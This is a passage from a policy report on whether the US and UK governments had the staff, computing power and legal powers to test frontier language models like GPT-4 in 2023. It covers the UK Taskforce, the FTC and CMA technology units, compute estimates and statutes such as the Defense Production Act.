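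Much of the proposed testing would also have checked whether a model worked well enough for a hospital or a government office. The briefing called for places to test models on the market for national security purposes. This was the right kind of institution for testing GPT-4, but the proposal lacked access to the model and did not describe any dangerous-capability evaluations.

### How the Taskforce got its money and its chair

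The government had by then agreed to set up a taskforce, which it announced on March 13 in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defense policy. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so the decision was not a response to that model.

On April 24 the government gave the Taskforce an initial £100 million. Its announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, compared the Taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Covid vaccines, and said the new body would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. Separately, ministers had promised about £900 million for a new supercomputer and other computing power.

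The Taskforce's first mandate was mostly to build and use AI. The Taskforce was meant to give the UK "sovereign" capabilities, meaning capabilities that did not depend on foreign companies, and to encourage businesses and public services to adopt foundation models. The £100 million was for infrastructure and public procurement, with the first pilot projects in public services due within six months. The announcement repeatedly mentioned safety and reliability but did not mention testing or evaluating models.

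The Taskforce had no chair at first. Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research funding agency ARIA, advised on its development while ministers looked for a permanent chair. Two days after the funding announcement, the Taskforce's head, who was also DSIT's head of digital regulation, briefed the AI Council on it.

If the Taskforce had spent its £100 million on testers, it could have employed about 590 of them for a year, even at the nearly £170,000 a year that a top-paid deputy director cost. That is many times the number of people OpenAI probably employed to evaluate risks. The Taskforce's first problem was finding suitable people and deciding what they should do.

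The Taskforce's priorities had changed by June 18, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair. *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* put safety research first and linked it to an international AI safety summit that the UK would host later in the year. It also reported that AI companies had promised early or priority access to their models to help the Taskforce build better evaluations. The Taskforce was still expected to find opportunities to use AI, but its published mandate now included evaluation, about three months after GPT-4's release.

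The AI Council met for the last time three days later. Members discussed what AI safety research the UK should pursue, according to the minutes (AI Council, 2023). They suggested working across disciplines and improving public understanding, and said the UK should try to influence AI systems before companies released them. DSIT planned to replace the Council with individual advisers whom officials could consult on particular issues.

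In September, Neil Lawrence questioned the decision to put the Taskforce in DSIT. He asked the Lords why the security work was not in the Ministry of Defence, since the US had recently set up its own AI task force in the Defense Department. He also pointed out that a central team can absorb new expertise quickly but often struggles to spread it to the rest of an organization.

A team in the Ministry of Defence would have been closer to the weapons scientists at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and might have found it easier to handle classified information. Academics and companies could work more openly with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair, tried to get some of both advantages by putting the director of GCHQ and the deputy national security adviser on its advisory board, alongside AI researchers from outside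 government.

Hogarth had never worked in government. He had founded the concert-listing company Songkick, co-written the *State of AI Report* since 2018 and invested in AI companies. This background gave him contacts among the researchers the Taskforce needed, but a financial interest in companies it might have to evaluate. He took the post without pay, kept his existing job, and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. He told the Lords that he and DSIT's most senior official had gone through every investment he had made.

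## Technology units in the Federal Trade Commission and the Competition and Markets Authority

While ministers looked for someone to chair the Taskforce, two regulators already had technical staff working on investigations of the largest technology companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law in the US, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) does the same in the UK. Both could legally require companies to hand over documents and answer questions. Their technologists helped lawyers decide what to request and understand the material they received.

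### The FTC's technologists from 1999 to 2023

The FTC opened an Internet Lab in 1999, where investigators looked for online fraud and saved web pages as evidence for court. It added a mobile technology unit in 2010 and created the post of chief technologist in 2011. Eight people had held that post by March 2024, according to the FTC's *Building Tech Capacity in Law Enforcement Agencies* (2024). They served less than two years each on average, which left little time to build a team.

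The mobile unit later became the Office of Technology Research and Investigation, whose staff did their own research. In 2017 they tested how quickly thieves use stolen data. They posted the details of about 100 invented consumers online, and within nine minutes of the second posting someone tried to use the details. The researchers had to design a realistic test, hide it from its subjects and measure the result, much as someone testing whether a chatbot can manipulate people has to do.

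In February 2023 the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to create a central Office of Technology (FTC, 2023). Its head, Stephanie Nguyen, had been a research scientist at MIT and had worked for the US Digital Service (Edwards, 2023, *FTC Creates Office of Technology*).

The new office was small, though press reports at the time did not make clear how small. FedScoop reported that it would double the number of technologists at the FTC, and Engadget's *The FTC is opening a tech-focused office to help it keep up* reported that it would more than double the number. Neither figure gives the office's size without the number of technologists the FTC started with. The whole agency had the equivalent of about 1,380 full-time staff, judging by the budget request in FindKnowDo's *FTC Chair Requests Funding for Additional Staff in FY 2024*. An office of 25 people would have made up less than 2 percent of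 that total.

Nguyen wrote in the FTC's *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission* that she planned to hire specialists in data security, software engineering, data science, digital markets, AI, machine learning and user interface design. Some of them might have known how to test a language model, but their top priority would be to support investigations and court cases, for example by checking whether a product sold as AI did what the seller claimed.

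The FTC later explained that the office generally did not do data science or build software, which it left to staff elsewhere in the agency. A machine learning engineer who joined it would therefore have spent more time advising lawyers than running experiments. The FTC also told a senator that it had hired outside consultants where it lacked expertise, many of them specialists in AI and computing.

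### Questions about a pricing algorithm

The FTC has published a hypothetical case to show how the office works. In it, lawyers are investigating a digital platform, and a technologist suggests questions for them to ask the company, such as how it develops its pricing algorithms and what inputs, variables and parameters the algorithms use.

The wording of a regulator's questions to a company matters. Suppose the regulator's lawyers suspect that a taxi app charges people more when their phone battery is low. If they ask whether the pricing algorithm uses battery level, the company can truthfully say no, even if the algorithm uses an "urgency score" that another program calculates partly from battery level. A technologist who has built such systems would ask for every input and how the company produces it. They would then ask for past price records, so that an analyst could compare similar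 journeys by customers with full and nearly empty batteries.

The office's best documented work from early 2023 also consisted of asking questions. On March 22, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the FTC asked the public for information about cloud computing. The technologists worked with lawyers to choose the topics and design the questions, and helped organize a panel of experts in May. They then sorted the replies by theme, including the fees customers pay to move their data elsewhere, contracts with a minimum spend, and the links between cloud computing and generative AI. This work required a good understanding of the industry but did not involve testing any systems.

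### The CMA's data unit

The CMA's unit was probably larger than the FTC's, and its staff did more of their own analysis. According to The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017), the CMA announced plans for a team of data scientists in November 2017. Its chief executive said then that the agency was doing much more digital work than five years earlier, the article reported. In May 2018 the CMA appointed Stefan Hunt to run the team and expected him to manage about 10 people. When it advertised the first jobs, the CMA (2018) said the unit would use the agency's legal powers to find out what companies' algorithms were doing.

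The CMA's Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit opened in February 2019. The CMA had recruited 15 data scientists by that May (CMA, 2019). Hunt (2022) reported in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* that the unit had almost 50 staff by June 2022. That was about one in 18 of the CMA's roughly 900 employees at the time.

The total of 50 includes specialists in recovering evidence from seized devices, managing documents and studying consumer behavior. About 25 of the staff worked on cases, alongside about 100 economists. Some of the data scientists and engineers had worked at technology companies. The unit also had technology insight advisers, who explained to lawyers and economists how a product worked. Hunt created the adviser team after finding that most of his data scientists wanted to write code and had little interest in qualitative casework.

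Hunt also found it somewhat easier than he expected to hire good technical staff, despite the pay. He attributed this largely to the CMA's public mission and its power to obtain data that no other organization could get. He had the most difficulty finding people who combined technical knowledge with management skills or an interest in competition law. The CMA's experience suggests that a government team with a clear purpose could have attracted model testers, especially junior ones.

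### A week of Google and Bing searches

The CMA's 2019–20 study of digital advertising shows what the unit could do. The CMA wanted to know whether Google's size gave it an advantage over Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Search engines use data on what people click to improve their results, so they should do better on searches they have received before. The unit set out to measure how many of Google's searches Bing had also received.

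Google and Bing gave the CMA a week of UK searches, with the search terms hashed to protect users' privacy. A hash function turns text into a code that is very hard to reverse, but the same text always produces the same code. The analysts could therefore see whether both search engines had received the same search without being able to read it.

They sorted the searches from common to rare and calculated the overlap in each direction. For moderately common search terms, about 25 percent of Google's searches also appeared in Bing's data, while more than 80 percent of Bing's appeared in Google's. For the rarest 30 percent, only 0.95 percent of Google's searches appeared in Bing's data, while more than 30 percent of Bing's appeared in Google's. Hunt concluded that Google's data on rare searches was over 30 times better.

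That figure probably exaggerates Google's advantage, because the method counts only exact matches. "Plumber in Leeds" and "plumbers Leeds" have unrelated codes, but a search engine could learn something about one from the other. The basic finding is still convincing. The study's three main analyses used about four terabytes of data in total, and economists at the CMA could not have produced the finding without people who knew how to handle that much.

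For another part of the study, the unit analyzed the results of an experiment that Google had designed and run. Google switched off third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers follow people between websites, and publishers' advertising revenue fell by about 70 percent.

Both analyses required skill with data and statistics, which a model tester also needs. But the analysts studied records of what people and systems had already done. They did not have to get a system to do something its developer had trained it to refuse, or judge whether a better prompt would have changed the result.

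Other work by the unit came closer to testing a language model. During the Covid pandemic, the CMA received over 15,000 consumer complaints in its busiest week. The unit used a neural network to identify the products in the complaints. It also trained a program on hand-labeled complaints to sort the rest by industry. These staff knew how to build a labeled data set and could have checked a model's answers against one. In 2022 the unit was also finishing its first experiment on consumers, an online test of how misleading environmental claims affect what people choose to buy. That experience would have been useful for running Google DeepMind's manipulation game.

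### The review of foundation models

On May 4, 2023, seven weeks after GPT-4's release, the CMA opened a review of foundation models. It set out three subjects in the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023):

- how companies compete to develop the models, and whether the cost of data, computing power and skilled staff keeps new companies out;
- how the models could affect competition in other markets, such as search engines and office software;
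- what risks consumers face, including false or misleading information.

The CMA planned to read existing research, send short information requests and meet developers, customers, academics and others. It also invited anyone interested to write in by June 2. By the time it published its report on September 18, it had heard from more than 70 organizations and individuals, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK CMA publishes initial report on regulation of AI* (2023). The report's proposed principles for the market included giving customers a choice of models and being open about the models' risks and limitations.

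The evidence plan did not include testing a model, and the CMA is not publicly known to have tested one for the review. The lack of testing is easy to defend for the first two subjects, since a test of GPT-4 would have revealed little about whether a start-up could afford enough processors. It is harder to defend for the third, because the CMA wanted to know whether market incentives were leading companies to produce accurate and safe models. Its staff could have asked several chatbots 500 questions about refunds and cancellation rights, had consumer lawyers mark the answers, and published the error rates. The unit had the skills to do this, and the public versions of the chatbots would have been enough. But the CMA had the equivalent of about seven full-time staff and four months to finish the review, so it may have reasonably decided that it had no time for testing.

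The CMA explicitly excluded artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and wider questions of AI alignment (whether systems pursue the goals their developers intend). It said other authorities or the government were better placed to handle the subjects it excluded. This was a fair reading of its legal duties, but the Taskforce did not yet have a published mandate to evaluate models.

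The CMA said when it published the report that it had prioritized foundation models in its 2022 survey of important future technologies. ChatGPT came out near the end of that year, so the survey may well have come first. The Tony Blair Institute's complaint that official advisers overlooked language models until ChatGPT therefore seems less fair to the CMA than to some other bodies. But the CMA was looking for threats to competition and consumers, and it did not start a public review until five months after ChatGPT's release.

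### Joint work on algorithm audits

The CMA also worked on methods for checking algorithms with the communications regulator Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In 2022 the four regulators published a paper on the benefits and harms of algorithms and another on auditing them. The second paper distinguished three types of audit. Governance audits check a company's procedures, empirical audits compare a system's inputs with its outputs, and technical audits examine the system's code and data.

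An empirical audit of a language model would need only query access, while a technical audit would need deep access. The regulators had worked out a useful general framework before ChatGPT existed, but they mainly discussed the market for audits and what role regulators should play in it. An official using the paper would still have needed to write the test questions and decide what score was worrying.

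### Whether either unit could have tested GPT-4

The CMA's unit could probably have run a modest test of whether GPT-4 helped fraudsters. Its engineers could have written software to send the model thousands of prompts, its behavioral scientists could have shown the emails it produced to volunteers, and its data scientists could have compared the results with emails that people had written. The unit already had a cloud computing platform for the analysis. The FTC knew a lot about fraud and had run experiments before, but its new office was still hiring and would probably have relied on consultants or on staff elsewhere in the agency.

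Neither unit is publicly known to have had anyone experienced in drawing out a frontier model's hidden abilities. Hunt argued in 2022 that regulators with good data teams need not be far behind technology companies in their methods, and that they mainly lacked knowledge of each company's systems. His view deserves some weight because he had worked with many people who had since moved to those companies. But he was writing about search, advertising and online shopping, where the basic methods were well known, whereas much of the useful method for GPT-4 was private knowledge.

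His staff were also busy. They worked on almost all the CMA's digital cases and could give most of them only a little time. Assigning five experienced data scientists to test GPT-4 would have removed a fifth of the people working on cases.

For testing the most dangerous capabilities, the agencies' remits would have been a bigger obstacle than their skills. Both could plausibly have justified testing whether a model could help commit fraud, since protecting consumers from fraud was part of their job. The FTC could also have tested whether a developer's safety claims were deceptive, and in July 2023 it sent OpenAI a legal demand for information. But helping a terrorist make a nerve agent is neither unfair competition nor, in any ordinary sense, a consumer problem, so a manager at either agency would have had trouble justifying staff time spent on it.

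The FTC had a precedent for borrowing scientific expertise. In the 1930s, its staff asked the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service for expert opinions when investigating false health claims in radio advertisements. In 2023, FTC staff could similarly have asked the Energy Department's weapons scientists to judge GPT-4's answers, if consumer protection law had given them a reason to.

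## Government computing power compared with the developers' clusters

An official at the FTC or the CMA needed only a laptop to query GPT-4, but a government needed its own processors to train a model from scratch, or to run, alter and study one whose weights it held. Training GPT-4 probably took 10,000 to 25,000 A100s, while running BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights that an international group of researchers released in July 2022, took about eight.

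### Counting the chips

Developers run large language models on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best public count of the UK's supply is in the government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), written by a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google. The panel found fewer than 1,000 A100 GPUs available to UK researchers in March 2023. Tursa in Edinburgh had 456, Wilkes3 in Cambridge had 320 and Baskerville in Birmingham had 208, for a total of 984. Another university machine, JADE, had 504 V100s, the generation before the A100.

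The panel compared this total with some much larger ones. Perlmutter, a US Energy Department machine in California, had about 6,000 A100s, and Leonardo in Italy had 14,000. OpenAI had used 10,000 GPUs in 2020, and Meta had used 21,400 A100s in 2022.

The company figures need adjustment. OpenAI's 10,000 GPUs were probably V100s. *GPT-4 Predictions*, an online forecast written before GPT-4's release, puts the A100 at about three times the V100's speed, so OpenAI's cluster was probably equivalent to about 3,300 A100s. Meta's total covers more than one cluster, and Meta did not use all of it for one model. It trained OPT-175B on more than 900 A100s, according to Anthropic's 2022 submission to the White House science office (OSTP) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which appears in their *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2023).

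The standard world ranking of supercomputers is a poor guide to AI work because it measures speed with the high-precision numbers that physics simulations need, while developers train language models mostly with 16-bit numbers. Leonardo managed 0.175 exaflops on the ranking test (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second), but the panel also credited it with 10 exaflops for AI. That is more than twice what its 14,000 A100s can normally do at 16 bits, so the figure probably includes a speedup from skipping zeros that few training runs could use. ARCHER2, the UK's most powerful public research machine, ranked 28th in the world but used ordinary processors instead of GPUs.

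Frontier, an Energy Department machine in Tennessee, was first in the ranking. It had 37,888 AMD GPUs, each rated at about 1.2 times the speed of Nvidia's A100 in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Owner or user | Machine | Chips | Rough equivalent in A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK universities | Tursa, Wilkes3 and Baskerville | 984 A100s | 984 |
| US Energy Department | Perlmutter | About 6,000 A100s | 6,000 |
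| US Energy Department | Frontier | 37,888 AMD GPUs | 46,000 |
| European supercomputing program | Leonardo | About 14,000 A100s | 14,000 |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Rented cluster | 10,000 GPUs, probably V100s | 3,300 |
| OpenAI, 2022 | Rented cluster for GPT-4 | 10,000 to 25,000 A100s (outside estimates) | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| Meta, 2022 | Owned and rented clusters | 21,400 A100s | 21,400 |

### How long GPT-4 would have taken to train

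Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. OpenAI has not published this number for GPT-4, so outsiders must estimate it. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, describes 10²⁹ FLOP as 5,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run, which puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

*GPT-4 Tokens*, an anonymous post that seems to repeat claims from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, gives more detailed numbers of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP on about 25,000 A100s, running for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent of their maximum speed. These numbers are consistent with each other, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because someone may have calculated one of them from the others. Another common guess is that OpenAI used 10,000 A100s, which would have taken about seven months. Both versions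 involve about the same total computation, which is all that matters for estimating how long another machine would have needed.

An A100 can do at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Assuming 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 35 percent of maximum speed:

days = 2 × 10²⁵ / (number of chips × 312 × 10¹² × 0.35 × 86,400)

- On Perlmutter's 6,000 A100s, the run would have taken about 350 days.
- On 1,000 A100s, it would have taken about 2,100 days, or nearly six years.
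- On Tursa alone, it would have taken almost 13 years.

The figure for 1,000 chips is too favourable to the UK, because its A100s were in three cities and chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The estimate of GPT-4's training compute could also be wrong. Epoch AI gives a low-precision estimate of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for Claude 3 Opus, a later Anthropic model that it thinks used a similar amount. Even at that level, Perlmutter would have needed about nine months, and 1,000 A100s would have needed more than four and a half years. The Future of Compute panel wrote that many machines last only about five years before they need replacing or a major upgrade.

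Frontier was the exception, since at the same 35 percent efficiency it could have finished the run in about 46 days. That estimate is optimistic because most software for training language models was written for Nvidia's chips, which Frontier does not use, but even at half that efficiency the run would have taken about three months. The US government therefore owned one machine powerful enough to train a model of GPT-4's size. It would have had to stop nearly all other work on a $600 million scientific supercomputer, and it would also have needed the data and a team with the right experience.

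Public machines compared much better with what the developers had needed for earlier models. The forecast's figures for GPT-3 imply about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which Perlmutter could have done in less than a week and 1,000 A100s in about a month. But Jack Clark of Anthropic later told a House committee that a frontier model had cost $1 million to $5 million to train in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million by 2022 and 2023. He based these figures on Anthropic's own work and on published research.

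### Running BLOOM on eight A100s

A tester does not need to train a model to evaluate it. To run one at a useful speed, the tester has to fit all its weights into the chips' memory. BLOOM's weights take up two bytes each:

176 billion × 2 bytes = 352 gigabytes

The larger version of the A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights fill 4.4 chips and the tester needs at least five. The smaller version has 40 gigabytes, and the tester needs at least nine.

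Five chips leave little room for the conversations. As BLOOM reads and writes, it stores two sets of 14,336 numbers in each of its 70 layers for every token (a word or part of a word):

2 × 14,336 × 70 × 2 bytes = about 4 megabytes per token

A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the length BLOOM's developers used in training, takes up about 8 gigabytes. Five large A100s have 48 gigabytes to spare, enough for five such conversations at once, and eight have 288 gigabytes, enough for about 35. Manufacturers commonly sold A100s in servers of eight, so one server was the natural choice. Testers could have used fewer chips by rounding each weight to one byte, but this might have slightly changed the behavior they were measuring.

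A tester needs 30,000 attempts to be fairly sure of catching an answer that a model gives once in 10,000 tries. If each attempt uses 1,000 tokens, that comes to 30 million tokens. BLOOM does roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the test takes about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Chips usually run far below their maximum speed when a model is writing text, but even at 5 percent of that speed, eight A100s would finish in about a day. Cloud companies charged $4 or $5 an hour for a large A100, so the test would have cost less than $1,000. Training GPT-4 took nearly two million times as many operations.

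Anthropic cited an even smaller example in its 2022 submission. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, had estimated that a research project on bias in GPT-3 needed less than $100 of computing. Public benchmarks are also cheap to run because they need little computing.

A government department could have used BLOOM to practice writing test tasks, drawing out a model's best performance and scoring the answers. Its weights were free to download from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. BLOOM was much less capable than GPT-4, so a low score would not have shown whether GPT-4 was dangerous.

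### Fine-tuning and looking inside the model

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it because the computer has to keep track of how it is changing each weight. The usual method stores the weight (2 bytes), the direction in which to adjust it (2 bytes), and a more precise copy of it with running averages of earlier adjustments (12 bytes). At 16 bytes per weight, BLOOM needs 2.8 terabytes. That takes 36 80 GB A100s before the computer has loaded any text, so a tester would probably have wanted 64.

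They would not have needed the chips for long. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token, so 64 A100s running at 35 percent of maximum speed would have finished training on 100 million tokens of examples in a little over four hours. Researchers could also have frozen the original weights and trained a small number of new ones alongside them, a method published in 2021. They would then have needed only one or two servers again, but this method might not have brought out a hidden ability as fully.

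Interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, varies a lot in how much computing it needs. Recording BLOOM's activations takes few extra chips but a lot of storage. Saving one set of activations from each layer takes about 2 megabytes per token, so ten million tokens would fill 20 terabytes.

Experiments on the activations can take more computing. To find which part of BLOOM recognizes a request for malicious code, researchers could switch off its 7,840 attention heads (the components that pass information from one word to another) one at a time and see when the answer changes. Testing each head on 100 prompts of 100 tokens means running the model 784,000 times. This would take eight A100s about nine hours if the chips ran as efficiently as in training.

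Researchers need much more computing power when they have to train new models, for example to see at what size a dangerous ability first appears. Training BLOOM took 384 A100s about four months on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. Tursa had enough chips to do the same, but its other users would have lost most of the machine until the run ended.

A government could not have done any of this to GPT-4 on its own machines, however many chips it had, because OpenAI held the weights.

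### Who could use the public machines

One server of eight A100s was equal to 0.8 percent of the UK's public supply of chips and 0.13 percent of Perlmutter's. There were enough chips for testing, but a government tester would still have needed permission to use them.

Universities and research councils controlled the UK machines and allocated time mainly to scientific projects. Tursa belonged to DiRAC, a service for theoretical research in subjects such as particle physics and astronomy. DiRAC's directors reported that the service was 120 percent oversubscribed. Wilkes3's operators had allocated all its time six months ahead, and Baskerville ran at an average of 82 percent of capacity, close to the practical maximum. An official who applied for a few weeks on one of these machines in March 2023 might have had to wait until the autumn.

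UK researchers with good projects were already using machines abroad. A team from Imperial College London and DeepMind got 850,000 GPU-hours on JUWELS Booster, a German machine, to calculate how electrons behave in molecules using a neural network. That work would have occupied all 984 of the UK's public A100s for 36 days. Commercial cloud services were too expensive and lacked fast enough connections between chips, and the team's industrial partners could not give them time on internal machines.

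Scientific machines were also poorly suited to sensitive tests. According to the UK government's review, users of public machines often had to publish their results. Officials would not have wanted to publish prompts that got a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, and they would have hesitated to put secret test questions on a computer shared with hundreds of academics.

Other parts of government had secure machines. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains the UK's nuclear warheads, simulated them on its own machines, and the Met Office used its machines to forecast the weather. Both gave outsiders little or no access. In the US, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory simulated nuclear weapons on Sierra, which had more than 17,000 V100s, equal to nearly 6,000 A100s. Sierra's operators could have run BLOOM on a tiny part of it, though there is no public evidence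 that they did. The number of GPUs at GCHQ and the US National Security Agency is secret.

Energy Department officials allocated most of Perlmutter's time to research the department supported. Researchers anywhere, including in the UK, could apply for time on Frontier through a competition called INCITE. A proposal to test a language model might have won time, but the competition ran only once a year, which was too slow for testing a newly released model.

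The simplest option for a department was to rent computing power in the cloud. One server with eight large A100s would have cost around $25,000 to $30,000 a month. The panel reported that some researchers found the cloud too expensive, but they were mostly trying to do large training runs or move huge data sets. The cloud had fewer drawbacks for a small testing team, as long as the team kept classified material off it. The Foundation Model Taskforce later avoided the academic queue by going through Downing Street's 10DS team.

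### The plans of early 2023

Both governments planned to provide much more public computing power, mostly for university researchers and small companies that could not afford to train large models.

In a law passed in 2020, the US Congress ordered a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force, 12 people from government, universities and private organizations, worked for 18 months and published its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem*, in January 2023. The task force proposed combining supercomputers, cloud services, data sets and test facilities, with access through a single website. It recommended that the resource provide both capacity, the ability to serve many users at once, and capability, the ability to train very large models.

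The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for the computers, data and other resources, in three rounds of $750 million two years apart. An organization to run the system would cost another $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation of its performance would cost $5 million a year.

The NAIRR could have helped testers, because the task force listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the research it hoped to support and proposed a secure zone for legally protected data. But the task force did not propose a government team to run the tests. Federal News Network reported that the system could begin operating within 21 months, or around October 2024, if Congress funded it, which Congress had not done by June 2023. A smaller pilot opened in 2024. CSET estimated that its computing power equaled roughly 5,000 H100s, the faster successor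 to the A100.

Four months before the task force reported, Clark (2022) made the case for the NAIRR to the Senate in *How testing and experimental infrastructure will let the United States take advantage*. He accepted that companies would continue to lead in training models, but he wanted academics to have enough computing power to work close behind them and help check whether the newest models were safe. He also suggested that NIST could help test the systems that researchers built on the NAIRR.

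In the UK, Ghahramani's panel recommended buying at least 3,000 top AI chips by summer 2023 and building an exascale machine, which can reach an exaflop on the standard ranking test, by 2026. The government published the final version of the panel's review on March 6. On March 15, the day after GPT-4's release, the Chancellor announced about £900 million in the spring budget for an exascale machine and an AI research resource. Suppliers had told the panel that an exascale machine would take about 18 months from contract to operation. Even the smaller AI machine, Isambard-AI, was not announced until September.

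The UK already had 984 A100s, so 3,000 new chips would have roughly quadrupled its supply. A GPT-4-sized training run would have taken nearly two years on 3,000 A100s, or about six months on 3,000 H100s, which the forecast rated at about four times the A100's speed for language models. The plan would therefore have put the UK close to where OpenAI had been in 2022, but OpenAI would have moved further ahead in the meantime. For testing, 3,000 A100s could have run 375 copies of BLOOM at once.

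The panel also suggested that public machines could host companies' models and give selected users controlled access to them, which was closer to what a tester needed. GovAI had asked for something similar during the consultation. In its submission, *Future of Compute Review*, Heim and Anderljung (2022) warned of the risks from AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to GovAI's summary, they recommended helping researchers outside the companies to examine such models, and extra review for users who want the most computing power.

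Heim and Anderljung, writing with Whittlestone, Avin and a researcher from OpenAI, later argued in *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* that the panel had not done enough to make sure people would use the new machines responsibly. They proposed closer checks on the largest users and a requirement for companies to report large training runs. The criticism is reasonable, because a public machine big enough to train a frontier model could produce a dangerous one. The panel had raised the issue, but only as something the government "may wish to consider." Officials would also have learned from reports of training runs which models to test before companies released them.

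### Anthropic's 100,000 GPUs

The largest figure in the debate came from Anthropic, which said, according to Ghahramani's panel, that the US public sector would need around 100,000 top GPUs to compete with private laboratories. That is about 100 times the UK's supply of A100s and more than any single cluster OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

Anthropic's original submission described a research cluster for the NAIRR. Anthropic estimated that it would cost about $4 billion over three years, or $1.50 per GPU per hour, and wanted about 30 percent of the computing power to go to a few projects that would build models as large as the companies' own. That share would have been 30,000 GPUs, slightly more than the highest estimate of GPT-4's cluster, so the proposed size is sensible if the goal is for universities to train frontier models. Anthropic did not expect the government to start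 with a cluster that large, and said the first version should be able to run at least one experiment on more than 100 chips.

Evaluating models takes far fewer chips than developing them. A team of 20 that wanted to run ten copies of BLOOM at all times would need 80 A100s. Fine-tuning two more copies would take 128, and setting aside 100 for interpretability research would bring the total to about 300, or 0.3 percent of Anthropic's figure. These would cost about $4 million a year at Anthropic's price, and perhaps $10 million to $13 million at the cloud companies' list prices. In its submission, Anthropic also described studying existing models as "relatively low-cost" compared with developing them.

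A better argument for a large public cluster is that people learn to test models by building them. Most people who had built the largest models worked for the companies. But a few hundred A100s were enough to train BLOOM, and someone who had worked on BLOOM would have been well qualified to test GPT-4. So the argument supports a cluster like the one the UK panel proposed much better than it supports one of 100,000 GPUs.

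The estimate of 300 chips depends on the model's size. If GPT-4 had ten times as many weights as BLOOM, and OpenAI had given them to the testers, the same work would have taken about 3,000 A100s, half as many as Perlmutter had and three times the UK's public supply. If OpenAI had instead let the testers run and fine-tune the model on OpenAI's computers, the testers would have needed hardly any chips of their own.

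## Legal powers to demand information or access

In early 2023, neither the US nor the UK had a law that entitled officials to test a frontier model, whether on the developer's computers or their own. Both governments could make legally enforceable demands for documents, answers or access under laws passed for other purposes, such as preparing for war or protecting personal data.

The last column of the table covers only publicly known uses that concerned a frontier model. It leaves out the many demands that Google, Meta and Microsoft had received about other parts of their businesses.

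| Power | Who held it | When it applied | What it could produce | Known use before November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The President, through the Commerce Department | When officials needed information to carry out the Act | Reports, records, testimony and inspections | None |
| FTC Act, section 6(b) | FTC | During a study of an industry | Written reports and documents | None |
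| FTC civil investigative demand | FTC | During an investigation of unfair or deceptive practices | Documents, answers and testimony | OpenAI, July 2023 |
| Export controls | Commerce Department | When a company exported a controlled item | A license application, and conditions on the license | None |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President | During a declared emergency with a foreign source | Investigation or restriction of foreign transactions | None |
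| Conditions on federal money | Congress, the President and agencies | When a company took a contract or grant | Whatever the company agreed to | None |
| Competition Act and Enterprise Act | CMA | During a competition case, merger review or formal market study | Documents and answers | None |
| Data Protection Act | Information Commissioner | When a company handled personal data | Information and inspections | None |
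| National Security and Investment Act | A UK minister | When an acquisition might threaten national security | Information, witnesses and conditions on the deal | None |

### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct industry to supply the military. Section 705 lets the President collect information to carry out the Act by requiring reports, taking sworn testimony and inspecting a company's records, "premises or property" (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*).

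Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to defense. The department last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

Before using section 705, officials have to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company then ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Willful refusal is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine would have been insignificant to OpenAI, but the prison term would have concerned its executives more. A company could challenge the demand in court as unrelated to national defense. An objection that its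 secrets might leak would have been weaker, because the Act makes it a crime to disclose confidential answers unless the President decides that secrecy would harm national defense.

It is unclear whether section 705 covers a running model. A government lawyer could argue that a model's weights are property and that prompting the model is a way of inspecting it. But the sentence on enforcing subpoenas mentions only testimony and documents. The next section lets courts order compliance with any provision of the Act, so the government could have tried that route, but a judge would have had to decide whether wording from 1950 applied to model weights on a rented server.

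Demanding OpenAI's test results would have been much easier to justify. The Commerce Department already had the delegated power in the autumn of 2022, when outside experts were testing early versions of GPT-4, and could have asked for their findings without a new law. There is no public sign that it considered doing so, and it may not have known about the tests. Section 703 of the Act, which lets agency heads hire people outside the normal civil service competition and pay them more, would also have helped with the staff shortage.

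### The FTC's orders and investigative demands

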